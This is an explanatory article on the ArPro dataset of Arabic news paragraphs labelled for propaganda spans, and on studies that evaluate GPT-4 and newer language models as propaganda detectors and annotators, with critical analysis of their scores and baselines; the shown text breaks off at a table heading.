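# Can GPT-4 annotate propaganda in Arabic news? The ArPro studies by Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam

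## What a propaganda span is and how people labelled 8,000 Arabic paragraphs

ArPro is a collection of 8,000 paragraphs from Arabic news articles in which trained readers marked the exact words that carry propaganda techniques, such as loaded language or name calling. Maram Hasanain, Fatema Ahmad and Firoj Alam built it at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, and used it to study GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2023. *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?* (Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam, 2024, which spells Ahmad's surname with an "e") describes the dataset and tests GPT-4 as a detector, which has to find the propaganda by itself. The companion paper, *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation* (Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam, 2023), tests GPT-4 as an annotator that replaces or assists human labellers. It was published in 2024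 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam wanted Arabic data because there was very little of it. Most work on automatic propaganda detection used English text. Alam had already helped to make an early Arabic set of 930 tweets from news accounts. *Overview of the WANLP 2022 Shared Task on Propaganda Detection in Arabic* (Alam, Mubarak and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that used it. Fourteen teams entered systems that named the techniques in a tweet, but only three tried to locate the words. The tweets also held few examples of most techniques, and only one of the red herring technique. A later Arabic set, from 2023, had 3,189 tweets and paragraphs but did not mark which words were propaganda.

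### From labelled outlets to labelled words

Researchers often start from a 1938 definition by the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which describes propaganda as an expression of opinion, or an action, by which people deliberately try to influence the opinions or actions of others towards a predetermined end. This definition depends on people's purpose, which is hard to judge from the text alone.

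Early detection systems learned from labels on whole news outlets, so every article from an outlet labelled propagandistic counted as an example of propaganda. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) objected that propagandistic outlets also publish objective reports, which make them look more credible, and that respected outlets sometimes publish pieces that push an agenda. A system trained on such labels may also learn to recognise the outlet instead of the propaganda. If it labels an article without explaining why, readers have no reason to believe the label.

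So they had professional annotators read 451 English news articles and mark each stretch of text that used one of 18 propaganda techniques. Such a stretch is called a span, and it has a start, an end and a label. They had first considered crowd workers, but found in trials that the average person was unlikely to see propaganda in a text that matched their own beliefs.

No theory sets the number of techniques at 18. Scholars' lists run from seven to several dozen, and Da San Martino and colleagues kept the techniques that appear in journalism and that a reader can judge from the article alone. They left out card stacking, the selective use of facts, because an annotator would have to look up what the article omits. A year later, in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) cut the list to 14 for a SemEval competition because some techniques were so rare that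 the competing systems would have had too few examples to learn from. They merged red herring and straw man with whataboutism, merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, and dropped obfuscation.

In 2023 Jakub Piskorski and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 23 techniques in six categories for a SemEval task on news in several languages. ArPro uses this taxonomy. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), a larger Arabic and English resource that Alam co-authored, keeps the same 23 techniques and builds on ArPro's annotations. The counts below are the span counts that Hasanain and colleagues report for the whole of ArPro.

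| Category | Techniques and number of spans | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | loaded language 10,388; exaggeration or minimisation 1,290; obfuscation, vagueness or confusion 756; repetition 166 | 12,600 |
| Reputation | name calling or labelling 2,012; questioning the reputation 776; doubt 303; appeal to hypocrisy 108; guilt by association 29 | 3,228 |
| Justification | appeal to authority 256; flag waving 237; appeal to fear or prejudice 125; appeal to popularity 56; appeal to values 52 | 726 |
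| Simplification | causal oversimplification 389; consequential oversimplification 110; false dilemma 79 | 578 |
| Call | slogans 144; conversation killer 72; appeal to time 70 | 286 |
| Distraction | red herring 50; whataboutism 28; straw man 25 | 103 |

Some of the techniques differ only slightly. Loaded language is any wording with a strong emotional charge, good or bad, while name calling covers only the label that a writer gives a person or group. Doubt attacks someone's competence or credibility, and questioning the reputation attacks their character. In the Arabic guidelines, the authors concede that questioning the reputation can count as a special case of doubt. They also give a rule for how much text to mark for each technique. For name calling, the span is the insulting noun or adjective, including any quotation marks around it. For doubt, the span is the words that cast doubt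 and the person or body they concern, without the wider context.

More than one technique can also apply to the same words. Hasanain and colleagues give the example of a paragraph in which Iran's leaders blame the West for a wave of protests and attribute the unrest to a "conspiracy" by the United States, Israel and Iranian "traitors" abroad. The paragraph contains loaded language, name calling and smears (also called questioning the reputation). "Traitors" and "the West" are labelled as name calling, but other techniques cover the same text. An annotator who marks only one technique per passage would therefore miss some of the labels.

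In the Iranian paragraph, the newspaper is reporting the Iranian leadership's charged words. A span marks a technique in the text, whoever is speaking, so it is not a judgment of the journalist or the outlet.

### How the paragraphs were chosen and labelled

The articles came from two sources. One was AraFacts, a dataset of claims that Arabic fact-checking sites had rated true or false, with links to pages that spread or denied each claim. The researchers kept the links to news sites, hypothesising that articles about disputed claims would contain more propaganda. The other was QCRI's own collection of 600,000 articles from more than 400 news sites.

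Software then extracted the text. None of the three standard tools worked well on every page, so the authors ran all three and kept the longest result. Splitting the articles at blank lines gave over four million paragraphs. From these they removed:

- text that a language detector did not recognise as Arabic
- paragraphs with leftover web code, or with a special character repeated more than three times
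- near-duplicates, meaning pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more (a measure of how alike two texts are, where 1 is the maximum)
- paragraphs shorter than 14 words or longer than 77.

About 2.65 million paragraphs remained. The authors took full articles from AraFacts so that later researchers could study propaganda across a whole article. They also randomly drew up to 30 paragraphs per news site from QCRI's store.

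That cap means a small site can contribute as much as a large broadcaster, which suits a dataset meant to cover many styles of writing. It also means that the share of propagandistic paragraphs in ArPro, 63%, is not an estimate of the share in Arabic news at large. The AraFacts articles are another reason not to generalize from that figure, since the researchers chose them in the hope of finding propaganda.

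Labelling took two phases. In the first, three of the seven general annotators read each paragraph and marked spans independently. Two pairs of expert consolidators carried out the second. All the annotators and consolidators were native Arabic speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the consolidators also had experience in Arabic language processing. An experienced annotator with a background in linguistics and journalism trained both groups through repeated pilot rounds, spot-checked their work and gave them feedback. The authors wrote the guidelines in Arabic, with examples from Arabic news, because they had found in an earlier project that guidelines in the language of the data capture its nuances better and are easier to use.

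Each consolidating pair saw every span that any of the three general annotators had marked, and could delete spans or add new ones. Pooling the spans makes sense because annotators overlook a lot in this task. In the 2019 English corpus, more of the disagreement came from one annotator missing a passage than from two labelling it differently. Da San Martino and colleagues found that 53% of the instances spotted by only one annotator were kept in the final labels, and a majority vote would have discarded them.

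The spans that the consolidators settled on are the gold labels, the answers against which both papers score GPT-4.

### What the dataset contains

ArPro's 8,000 paragraphs come from 2,810 articles on 300 news sites and contain about 278,000 words. News and politics make up two thirds of the paragraphs. At least one propaganda technique appears in 73% of general news paragraphs, 62% of politics paragraphs, 47% of health paragraphs and 26% of travel paragraphs, though there are only 65 travel paragraphs.

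Loaded language is by far the most common technique, making up 59% of the 17,521 actual spans. Hasanain and colleagues put it at about half of all labels (10,388 of 20,487) because their total includes 2,966 paragraphs with the placeholder label "no technique". The rarest techniques are guilt by association (29 cases), whataboutism (28) and straw man (25).

The authors split the paragraphs into 6,002 for training, 672 for development and 1,326 for testing, keeping the mix of techniques similar in each part. The test set has only four straw men, four cases of whataboutism and five of guilt by association. Scores on so few cases are weak evidence of whether a model can detect these techniques. The authors leave open whether such techniques are in fact rare in news reporting.

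When it was published, ArPro had more paragraphs than any other single-language dataset of its kind. QCRI released it publicly as *ArMPro*, under a licence that allows sharing and adaptation for non-commercial purposes. The release includes four versions of the labels: propaganda or not, the six categories, the 23 techniques, and the full spans.

### How far people agreed

Two people who label at random will sometimes agree, and they will agree often if one label is very common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If two annotators differ on 20% of paragraphs and would differ on 40% by chance, alpha is 0.5. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

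Alpha works for labels on a whole paragraph. For spans, the researchers used gamma, which also accounts for position. It finds the best-fitting pairing of two annotators' spans, adds up the differences in boundaries and labels, and compares the sum with what chance would produce. It can also handle overlapping spans, as in the Iranian example.

Agreement among the general annotators alone was low, even though they were trained native speakers with written guidelines. Alpha was 0.243 for which techniques a paragraph contains and 0.296 for whether it contains any propaganda. A common rule of thumb for such statistics rates values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair". The second figure is more striking because confusion between techniques, such as doubt and smears, can't explain disagreement on a yes-or-no question.

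Agreement between each general annotator and the consolidated labels was higher.

| Annotator compared with the consolidated labels | Techniques (alpha) | Propaganda or not (alpha) | Spans (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.810 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.448 | 0.697 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.668 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.351 | 0.637 | 0.397 |
| 5 | 0.308 | 0.541 | 0.651 |
| 6 | 0.270 | 0.537 | 0.653 |
| 7 | 0.234 | 0.461 | 0.510 |
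| Average, as published | 0.375 | 0.622 | 0.546 |

The running text of the paper gives 0.335 for the techniques where the table has 0.375. The seven rows average to the table's figure, so 0.335 is probably a slip. (The gamma rows average 0.541, a trivial difference from the printed 0.546.)

Naming the right techniques and marking the right words are rather different skills. Annotator 2 came second of the seven annotators on techniques but last on spans. Annotator 6 was next to last on techniques but had the second-best gamma.

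Hasanain and colleagues take the gap between the two sets of figures as a sign of how much the expert phase matters. It does matter, but the gap overstates the case. The consolidators worked from a screen that already held the general annotators' spans, so every span they left in place counts as agreement. The averages of 0.375, 0.622 and 0.546 measure how much of each person's work survived review, and an expert who read the paragraph cold would presumably have agreed less. (The same caution applies to GPT-4's agreement with the experts when its prompt includes the pooled annotations.)

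Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam do not report gamma for agreement among the general annotators. As a rough guide, gamma for spans with labels in the 2019 English corpus was 0.24 and 0.28 between annotators working independently, and from 0.39 to 0.74 between each annotator and the final version.

Trained people disagree about how to label propaganda, and the gold labels are one careful resolution of those disagreements. A model's score measures its agreement with these labels, so a model can lose points for a defensible reading.

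### How the scores work

Precision is the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

Two scores can summarise a model's performance across the 23 techniques. Micro-F1 pools all the cases and computes F1 once, so common techniques count most. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each technique and averages the results, so straw man counts as much as loaded language. Suppose a test has 90 cases of loaded language and 10 of doubt, and a model finds all the loaded language, misses all the doubt and raises no false alarms. Its micro-F1 is 0.95 and its macro-F1 is 0.50. Alam and colleagues report a wider gap in the 2022 competition on Arabic tweets, where one system tied for third place with a micro-F1 of 0.602 and a macro-F1 of 0.068.

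A model may find the right passage but stop a few words short, so overlap F1 gives partial credit for spans. In the version that Da San Martino and colleagues set out in 2019, a predicted span earns credit only where it overlaps a gold span with the same label. Precision is the number of shared characters divided by the length of the predicted span, averaged over all predicted spans. Recall divides by the length of the gold span instead and averages over all gold spans.

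For example, a paragraph's gold labels might be loaded language at characters 10 to 30 and name calling at 40 to 50. A model might mark loaded language at 10 to 20 and doubt at 40 to 50.

- Precision: the loaded-language span lies wholly inside the gold one and earns 10/10. The doubt span has the wrong label and earns 0. The average is 0.5.
- Recall: the model covered 10 of the 20 characters of gold loaded language, which earns 0.5, and none of the name calling under its proper label. The average is 0.25.
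- F1: 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33.

The wrong label lowers the model's score more here than the wrong boundary does. If the model had written "name calling" instead of "doubt" and kept all the same boundaries, precision would be 1, recall 0.75 and F1 0.86. Marking too much text also lowers the score. A single loaded-language span over characters 0 to 100 would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.29.

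The 2019 formulas are the ones to use for recomputing such scores, since Da San Martino and colleagues reverse the two divisors in the SemEval-2020 paper. For ArPro, Hasanain and colleagues report both micro and macro overlap F1.

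## GPT-4 as a detector, and newer models on the same task

In the LREC-COLING paper, Hasanain and colleagues ran GPT-4 on ArPro's 1,326 test paragraphs and set it four tasks, each more detailed than the one before:

- decide whether a paragraph uses any propaganda technique
- name the categories it contains, out of six
- name the techniques it contains, out of 23
- quote the words that carry each technique and give their start and end positions.

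The correct answers to all four come from the gold spans. When a model names categories or techniques, the placeholder "no technique" also counts as a label.

To make the experiment repeatable, the researchers used version 0314 of GPT-4 and set its temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable next word each time. They ran the first three tasks with instructions only, then again with three solved examples. Software picked examples from the training set that resembled the test paragraph but differed from each other. The researchers gave GPT-4 no examples for the span task. They tried several prompts on part of the development set and kept the best one for each task. The printed prompts list the techniques but leave out the definitions and the rules on how much text to mark, both of which were in the annotators' guidelines.

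For comparison, they fine-tuned two much smaller models, AraBERT (pretrained on Arabic text) and XLM-RoBERTa (pretrained on text in many languages), on the 6,002 training paragraphs. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the scores. They didn't fine-tune a model for spans, so they compared GPT-4 only with random guessing on that task.

Each cell below gives micro-F1 and then macro-F1.

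| System | Propaganda or not | Six categories | 23 techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.510 / 0.503 | 0.215 / 0.161 | 0.078 / 0.055 |
| AraBERT, fine-tuned | 0.767 / 0.750 | 0.656 / 0.321 | 0.543 / 0.086 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.627 / 0.386 | 0.595 / 0.244 | 0.608 / 0.128 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.526 / 0.510 | 0.540 / 0.341 | 0.372 / 0.156 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 0.592 / 0.590 | 0.587 / 0.385 | 0.467 / 0.212 |

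Hasanain and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 gets worse as the task gets more detailed, and that fine-tuned models "consistently outperform" it when it is given no examples. Both conclusions need qualifying. Scores on tasks with different numbers of labels aren't directly comparable, and relative to random guessing, GPT-4 did worst on the simplest task, telling propaganda from other text. Without examples, it scored only 0.016 above random guessing on that task, a difference that could be due to chance.

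### The yes-or-no task

A coin toss is also too easy a baseline, because 832 of the 1,326 test paragraphs are propagandistic. A program that labeled every paragraph propagandistic would be right 62.7% of the time. Its micro-F1 would be 0.627, since micro-F1 equals accuracy when each paragraph gets exactly one of two labels. GPT-4 scored lower than that both times.

The program's F1 would be 0.771 for propagandistic paragraphs and 0 for the rest, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.386. XLM-RoBERTa has exactly the same scores as the program, with a micro-F1 of 0.627 and a macro-F1 of 0.386. It almost certainly gave every paragraph the same label in all five runs, which means that the fine-tuning failed. It beats GPT-4 in micro-F1 only because most paragraphs in the test set are propagandistic, and GPT-4's macro-F1 is far higher. AraBERT beats GPT-4 by a wide margin on both measures.

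Hasanain and colleagues don't give GPT-4's precision and recall, but its two scores and the sizes of the two groups leave only two possibilities. When given three examples, GPT-4 either found about 53% of the propagandistic paragraphs and correctly labelled 70% of the others, or found about 42% and correctly labelled 89%. In both cases it labelled too few paragraphs propagandistic, probably because a single loaded phrase makes a paragraph propagandistic in ArPro. The researchers' prompt mentioned "any propaganda technique", but they didn't tell GPT-4 that one phrase was enough.

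### Common labels, rare labels

The claim that fine-tuned models consistently outperform GPT-4 holds for micro-F1, but not for macro-F1 on the categories or the techniques. On both, GPT-4 has a higher macro-F1 than the two fine-tuned models even without examples. With three examples, GPT-4 scores 0.385 on categories, compared with 0.321 for AraBERT, and 0.212 on techniques, compared with 0.128 for XLM-RoBERTa.

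The rare techniques explain the difference. The training set has 7,862 spans of loaded language but only 20 of whataboutism and 19 of straw man. A model trained on this set reduces its errors fastest by getting the common labels right, and never predicting a straw man adds almost nothing to its error. GPT-4, which did not learn the labels from this set, had presumably seen terms such as "straw man" in its own training text and could try to apply them from the name alone. Each rare technique that it gets partly right raises its macro-F1.

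The small models' macro-F1 scores suggest that they had learned few of the labels. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across 24 labels, the 23 techniques plus "no technique". AraBERT's 0.086 means that its F1 scores add up to about 2.1, which three common labels could account for alone. GPT-4's scores with three examples add up to about 5.1. Kmainasi and colleagues later published scores for each technique from a larger fine-tuned model, and these follow the same pattern. The model reached an F1 of 0.798 on loaded language and 0.562 on name calling, but 0 on 11 of the 14 techniques with fewer than 20 test cases.

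GPT-4's advantage on rare techniques may still be partly luck. If a model finds one of the four straw man examples in the test set and raises no false alarms, its F1 for straw man is 0.4, which adds 0.017 to its macro-F1. Five chance gains of that size would account for GPT-4's entire lead over XLM-RoBERTa. Hasanain and colleagues give no scores for individual techniques, so the paper doesn't show which ones GPT-4 recognised.

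On categories, GPT-4 given three examples has a micro-F1 score of 0.587, nearly the same as XLM-RoBERTa's 0.595. Both scores are higher than the 0.484 that a program would score by always answering "manipulative wording".

### Finding the exact words

GPT-4 did very badly on spans. Its overlap F1 was 0.117 (micro) and 0.102 (macro), compared with 0.010 for a program that assigned random labels to random stretches of text. Kmainasi and colleagues have since added a tougher baseline, which always marks the whole text as loaded language. It scores 0.082, only 0.035 below GPT-4's micro F1.

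Part of the trouble was that GPT-4 could name a technique and quote the right words but give start and end positions that didn't match the quote. Hasanain and colleagues suggest that it may have handled the parts of the answer as separate subtasks. Kmainasi and colleagues point to the way language models receive text as tokens, which are often several letters long. A model therefore has no direct access to character positions, and its counts are unreliable.

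Hasanain and colleagues repaired the answers by ignoring GPT-4's positions, searching the paragraph for the quoted words and marking the first place they occur. This can mark the wrong place if the words occur more than once. For example, if a paragraph uses "regime" neutrally in its first line and as an insult in its third, and GPT-4 flags the insult, the repair marks the neutral use and GPT-4 gets no credit. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were, but they probably explain little of the low score, since the paragraphs have at most 77 words and most quoted phrases would appear only once.

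Kmainasi and colleagues use two formats that avoid character positions. In one, the model copies out the text and puts tags around each span. In the other, it lists each span with its technique and identifies which occurrence of the words is meant. The first format fails if the model changes the text while copying it, and the second fails if the quoted words don't match the original exactly. The same fine-tuned model scored 0.421 on Arabic with tags and 0.374 with lists.

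Hasanain and colleagues also ran GPT-4, again without examples, on news sentences in six other languages. The sentences came from the SemEval-2023 competition, which used the same 23 propaganda techniques.

| Language | Texts | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Random, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 610 | 0.138 | 0.101 | 0.017 |
| Arabic (ArPro) | 1,326 | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| Italian | 882 | 0.115 | 0.074 | 0.015 |
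| English | 3,127 | 0.111 | 0.078 | 0.008 |
| Russian | 515 | 0.073 | 0.048 | 0.011 |
| Polish | 800 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.011 |
| German | 522 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.012 |

The authors say the low scores are especially noticeable in languages with fewer resources, such as Polish and Russian, but this doesn't fit the table very well, because German has the lowest micro-F1 and English scores below French and Italian. The articles and annotators also differ between languages, so small gaps in the scores mean little. But Arabic is near the top, so GPT-4's poor result on ArPro isn't specific to Arabic.

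### An English study with an unfair baseline

Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, tested GPT-3.5, a later version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on six of the more common techniques in the English corpus from 2019. They tried several kinds of prompt, including some that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 had the best result, a macro-F1 of 0.16, compared with 0.67 for their main baseline, a system built on the small model RoBERTa. None of the three models came close to the baseline on any of the six techniques.

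The two figures almost certainly measure different tasks. The 0.67 comes from an entry in the SemEval-2020 competition, which Da San Martino and colleagues split into two subtasks: finding propaganda spans, and naming the technique used in spans the organisers supplied. *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Jurkiewicz, Borchmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the entry that Jose and Greenstadt used as their baseline. It had separate models for the two subtasks, and the model that named techniques received the span as part of its input.

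Jose and Greenstadt's language models had to find the phrases as well as label them. At finding phrases alone, the ApplicaAI team scored 0.49 and the winning team scored 0.52, according to *aschern at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020). Neither team had to name the right technique to earn those scores, so a system that had to do both jobs could hardly have reached 0.67.

Jose and Greenstadt's other baseline, the neural network from the 2019 paper that introduced the corpus, is fairer because it both finds and labels spans. Its macro-F1 was 0.14, so GPT-4 did slightly better than an older specialised system, though both did badly.

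The language models also raised many false alarms in English. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.55 for exaggeration or minimisation but a precision of only 0.06. Jose and Greenstadt wonder whether some of the false alarms are real cases that the annotators missed. That is plausible, because annotators of this corpus often overlooked passages, but someone would have to read the flagged phrases to check.

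Fine-tuning did not improve GPT-3.5's average score in this study. Jose and Greenstadt trained a separate version for each technique, and the average score was 0.11, compared with 0.12 for the original model with a plain prompt.

### Newer models on ArPro

In August 2026 Kmainasi and colleagues published scores for newer models on Arabic and compared them with GPT-4's score of 0.117 for spans. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The GPT-4 row below comes from the 2024 paper, and the other rows come from *ProBel*.

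| System | Spans (micro overlap F1) | Propaganda or not (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 0.082 | 0.380 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.117 | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.200 | 0.553 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning | 0.148 | 0.505 |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.595 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.218 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | 0.093 | 0.439 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five examples | 0.200 | 0.669 |
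| AraBERT, fine-tuned for each task | 0.249 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Arabic spans only | 0.421 | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on all tasks in both languages | 0.411 | 0.763 |

GPT-5 with reasoning scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4 on spans, though some of the gain may come from the better answer format. It still scored only about half as high as the fine-tuned Qwen model. The results also supply the comparison missing in 2024, and even AraBERT, a far smaller model, scored higher than GPT-5 on spans.

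The table probably understates what the large models can do, because Kmainasi and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini no solved examples and asked them to do all the tasks in a single prompt. Qwen's span score more than doubled when its prompt included five similar paragraphs with their answers, which brought it level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Examples can show a model things that a list of techniques can't, such as how mild a phrase can be and still count as loaded language. A fine-tuned model learns such distinctions from thousands of examples. The Qwen model fine-tuned on Arabic spans was trained on 18,453 Arabic texts, including tweets, about three times as many as in ArPro's training set.

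Prompts affect the yes-or-no scores too. *PropXplain* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset that adds written explanations to propaganda labels, reports a micro-F1 of 0.575 and a macro-F1 of 0.567 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. It also reports a macro-F1 of 0.588 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, without fine-tuning. Kmainasi and colleagues got 0.672 from the same model with a different prompt. The gap between the two Llama scores is larger than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5 with reasoning, so the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on this task is weak evidence of progress.

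Fine-tuned models have hardly improved on the yes-or-no task. AraBERT's macro-F1 was 0.750 when it trained on ArPro alone and 0.746 with the larger training set. The best result in *ProBel*, from a fine-tuned Llama model, is 0.778. The labels may partly limit these scores, since trained annotators often disagreed about them.

The two papers' scores for categories and techniques aren't comparable, because Kmainasi and colleagues appear not to count "no technique" as a label. A program that always names the most common category scores 0.558 in *ProBel* but would score 0.484 under the 2024 rules. GPT-5 with reasoning has a lower micro-F1 than GPT-4 with three examples on both categories (0.467 against 0.587) and techniques (0.358 against 0.467), but this doesn't show that it is worse at the task. No prompted model in *ProBel* beat the program's 0.558 on Arabic categories, or the 0.466 that an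 equivalent program scored on techniques.

The papers report slightly different shares of propagandistic texts in the Arabic test set, although Kmainasi and colleagues call their split identical to the one used to test GPT-4 and both have 1,326 texts. The share is 62.7% in the 2024 paper and 61.3% in *PropXplain*, the source of the later Arabic splits, a difference of about 19 texts. The baseline of 0.380 in *ProBel* fits the lower share, since the higher one would give 0.386.

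Neither group explains the change. AraBERT's micro-F1 also differs slightly, at 0.767 in the 2024 paper and 0.762 in *PropXplain*, although Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues cite the earlier paper for it. Correcting some labels and rescoring could explain both differences, but the test set may instead contain some different texts. If only 19 labels changed, no model's share of correct yes-or-no answers could change by more than 0.014. A change of that size wouldn't affect the ranking on spans.

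*Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, 2026), the most recent evaluation to use ArPro, compared 67 systems on 43 Arabic tasks in November 2026. Many of the systems were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. One task was a yes-or-no test on 300 ArPro paragraphs, but the paper gives no separate score for it. It reports only an average over six tasks on news and claims, which also include spotting machine-written text and checking whether tweets make factual claims. The decision model Jev 1.14.0 averaged 70.6 out of 100 on these tasks, and Gemma-4-31B, an open language model from Google, averaged 68.6.

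Even a separate ArPro score from that study would need careful interpretation, because Elsafty and colleagues use the F1 of the propagandistic label alone. A program that labelled everything propagandistic would score 0.77 on that measure if the sample had the same mix of labels as ArPro's test set. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear to be the newest proprietary models with published scores on ArPro's spans.

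## GPT-4 as an annotator in three roles

In the companion paper, Hasanain and colleagues had GPT-4 do parts of the work that people had done when they built ArPro. They ran it on all 6,002 training paragraphs and compared its labels with the gold labels. The model version and the temperature of zero were the same as in the detection tests, and the prompts again contained no solved examples. GPT-4 played three roles, each with more help from the human annotators than the last:

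- As an annotator, it did the same span task as in the detection tests, with only the paragraph and the list of 23 techniques to go on.
- As a selector, it also received the names of the techniques that the three general annotators had marked in that paragraph, without the words. It had to choose the techniques it was most confident about and find the words and positions itself.
- As a consolidator, it received all the spans that the three people had marked, each with its technique. It had to choose the ones it was most confident about and return only those.

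Human experts consolidating the annotations could edit them by moving a boundary, changing a label or adding a span that everyone had missed. In a January 2024 version of the paper, Hasanain and colleagues say they tried to describe this editing in pilot prompts, but GPT-4 did not seem to understand the idea and changed nothing. As a consolidator, GPT-4 could therefore only keep or delete spans.

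They also tried Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found it about as good as GPT-4. The open models they tested either did worse or could not follow the task. The paper gives no scores for any of these models.

| Role | Micro-F1 | Micro-F1 after position repair | Gamma | Alpha for techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 0.050 | 0.117 | 0.247 | 0.081 |
| Selector | 0.137 | 0.297 | 0.477 | 0.373 |
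| Consolidator | 0.671 | 0.670 | 0.609 | 0.420 |

Both F1 columns show overlap F1 for spans. Gamma and alpha measure GPT-4's agreement with the gold labels. The alpha values come from the preprint because Hasanain and colleagues left them out of the published paper.

Position repair more than doubles the first two F1 scores. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) calls positions produced this way "informed guesses". The consolidator needed no repair because it copied positions that people had already marked.

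With positions corrected, giving GPT-4 the names of the techniques raised micro-F1 by 0.18, and adding the marked words raised it by another 0.37. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling GPT-4 where the propaganda might be, which is the part of the task it does worst.

Alpha doesn't depend on positions, so it measures only whether GPT-4 picked the right techniques. When GPT-4 worked alone in the annotator role, its alpha was 0.081, which is close to chance. The lowest alpha among the seven general annotators was 0.234. Wrong positions therefore explain only some of GPT-4's failure in this role.

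### The 38% improvement over people

Hasanain and colleagues report that GPT-4 as a consolidator agreed with the experts 38% better than the general annotators did. The published paper shows this in a bar chart without values, but the January 2024 version gives them. Gamma was 0.540 for the general annotators and, after position repair, 0.594 for GPT-4 as a selector and 0.730 for GPT-4 as a consolidator. These figures give an improvement of 35%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

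The consolidator's gamma of 0.730 is puzzling, because it was 0.609 before repair and the repair left micro-F1 practically unchanged (0.671 before, 0.670 after). A repair that moved almost no spans should hardly have changed gamma. The two gammas were probably not calculated in the same way, perhaps because they cover different paragraphs. With 0.609, the improvement over people is only 13%.

A bigger problem is that each general annotator started from a bare paragraph, while GPT-4 started from the finished work of three annotators. The fair comparison is with GPT-4 in the annotator role, which the chart omits. Its only published gamma in that role is 0.247, less than half the human figure. This gamma was calculated before position repair, so it somewhat understates GPT-4's agreement, but the alpha of 0.081 also suggests that agreement is weak.

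Alpha also makes the consolidator look less impressive. Its 0.420 is a little above the general annotators' average of 0.375, but two of the seven annotators scored higher (0.598 and 0.448) and a third scored exactly the same. They had no one else's labels to choose from. (The human figures cover the whole dataset and GPT-4's only the training part, so small differences mean little.)

GPT-4 may have been "learning from the given initial annotations", as Hasanain and colleagues write, but a program that copied all of those annotations would also have agreed with the experts much more closely than GPT-4 did on its own.

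### What would happen if nobody deleted anything

The experts made the gold labels by editing the general annotators' pooled spans. GPT-4 received the same pool, so its prompt already contained many of the correct spans with their correct labels. Its score of 0.671 has to be compared with what simple rules would score on that pool.

One such rule is to keep every span. If the experts kept a share *s* of the pool and changed nothing else, this rule would have a precision of *s* and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 2*s* ÷ (1 + *s*). That is 0.57 if the experts kept 40% of the spans, 0.67 if they kept half and 0.75 if they kept 60%. GPT-4's selection does better than this rule only if the experts threw out about half of the spans or more.

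Hasanain and colleagues don't report how many spans the experts discarded. In the English corpus from 2019, the final labels kept 53% of the instances that only one annotator spotted, and spans that several people marked were presumably kept more often. If the experts kept 53% here too, the rule would score 0.69, slightly more than GPT-4. Experts also add spans of their own, which lowers recall. If they added one in ten of the gold spans, the score would fall to 0.67, the same as GPT-4's.

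This calculation is rough because it treats each pooled span as either right or wrong, whereas overlap F1 gives partial credit, and because ArPro's experts may have been stricter than the English ones. But it shows that a score of 0.671 is compatible with GPT-4 adding nothing.

Another simple rule is a majority vote, which keeps a span if at least two of the three people marked it. This would lose many good spans, but comparing GPT-4 with it would show whether GPT-4 does more than count votes. It is unclear whether GPT-4 could count them. The preprint defines the pool as a union of sets, in which identical spans appear only once, but the published paper calls it a list, which could contain repeats. If GPT-4 received the same span three times, the repetition was a strong hint that the span was right.

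The published paper doesn't report results for either rule. Its baselines, random labelling and GPT-4 working alone, appear only in the tests on new text described below. If GPT-4 beat both rules, that would be good evidence that it can judge other people's annotations. If keeping everything did as well, a project would not need the GPT-4 step. The paper announces the release of the individual human annotations, which are enough to run this check.

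Even if GPT-4 worked well as a consolidator, it would replace only the two experts, so each paragraph would still need three general annotators. The experts are probably harder to hire, so the saving could still matter, but the paper contains no figures on cost or time. In this role, GPT-4 can't add spans, so it couldn't recover anything that all three general annotators missed.

### Why agreement on doubt looks so high

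The paper also lists the five techniques with the highest gamma in each role, with gamma calculated after position repair. A dash marks a technique outside the top five for that role.

| Technique | As annotator | As selector | As consolidator |
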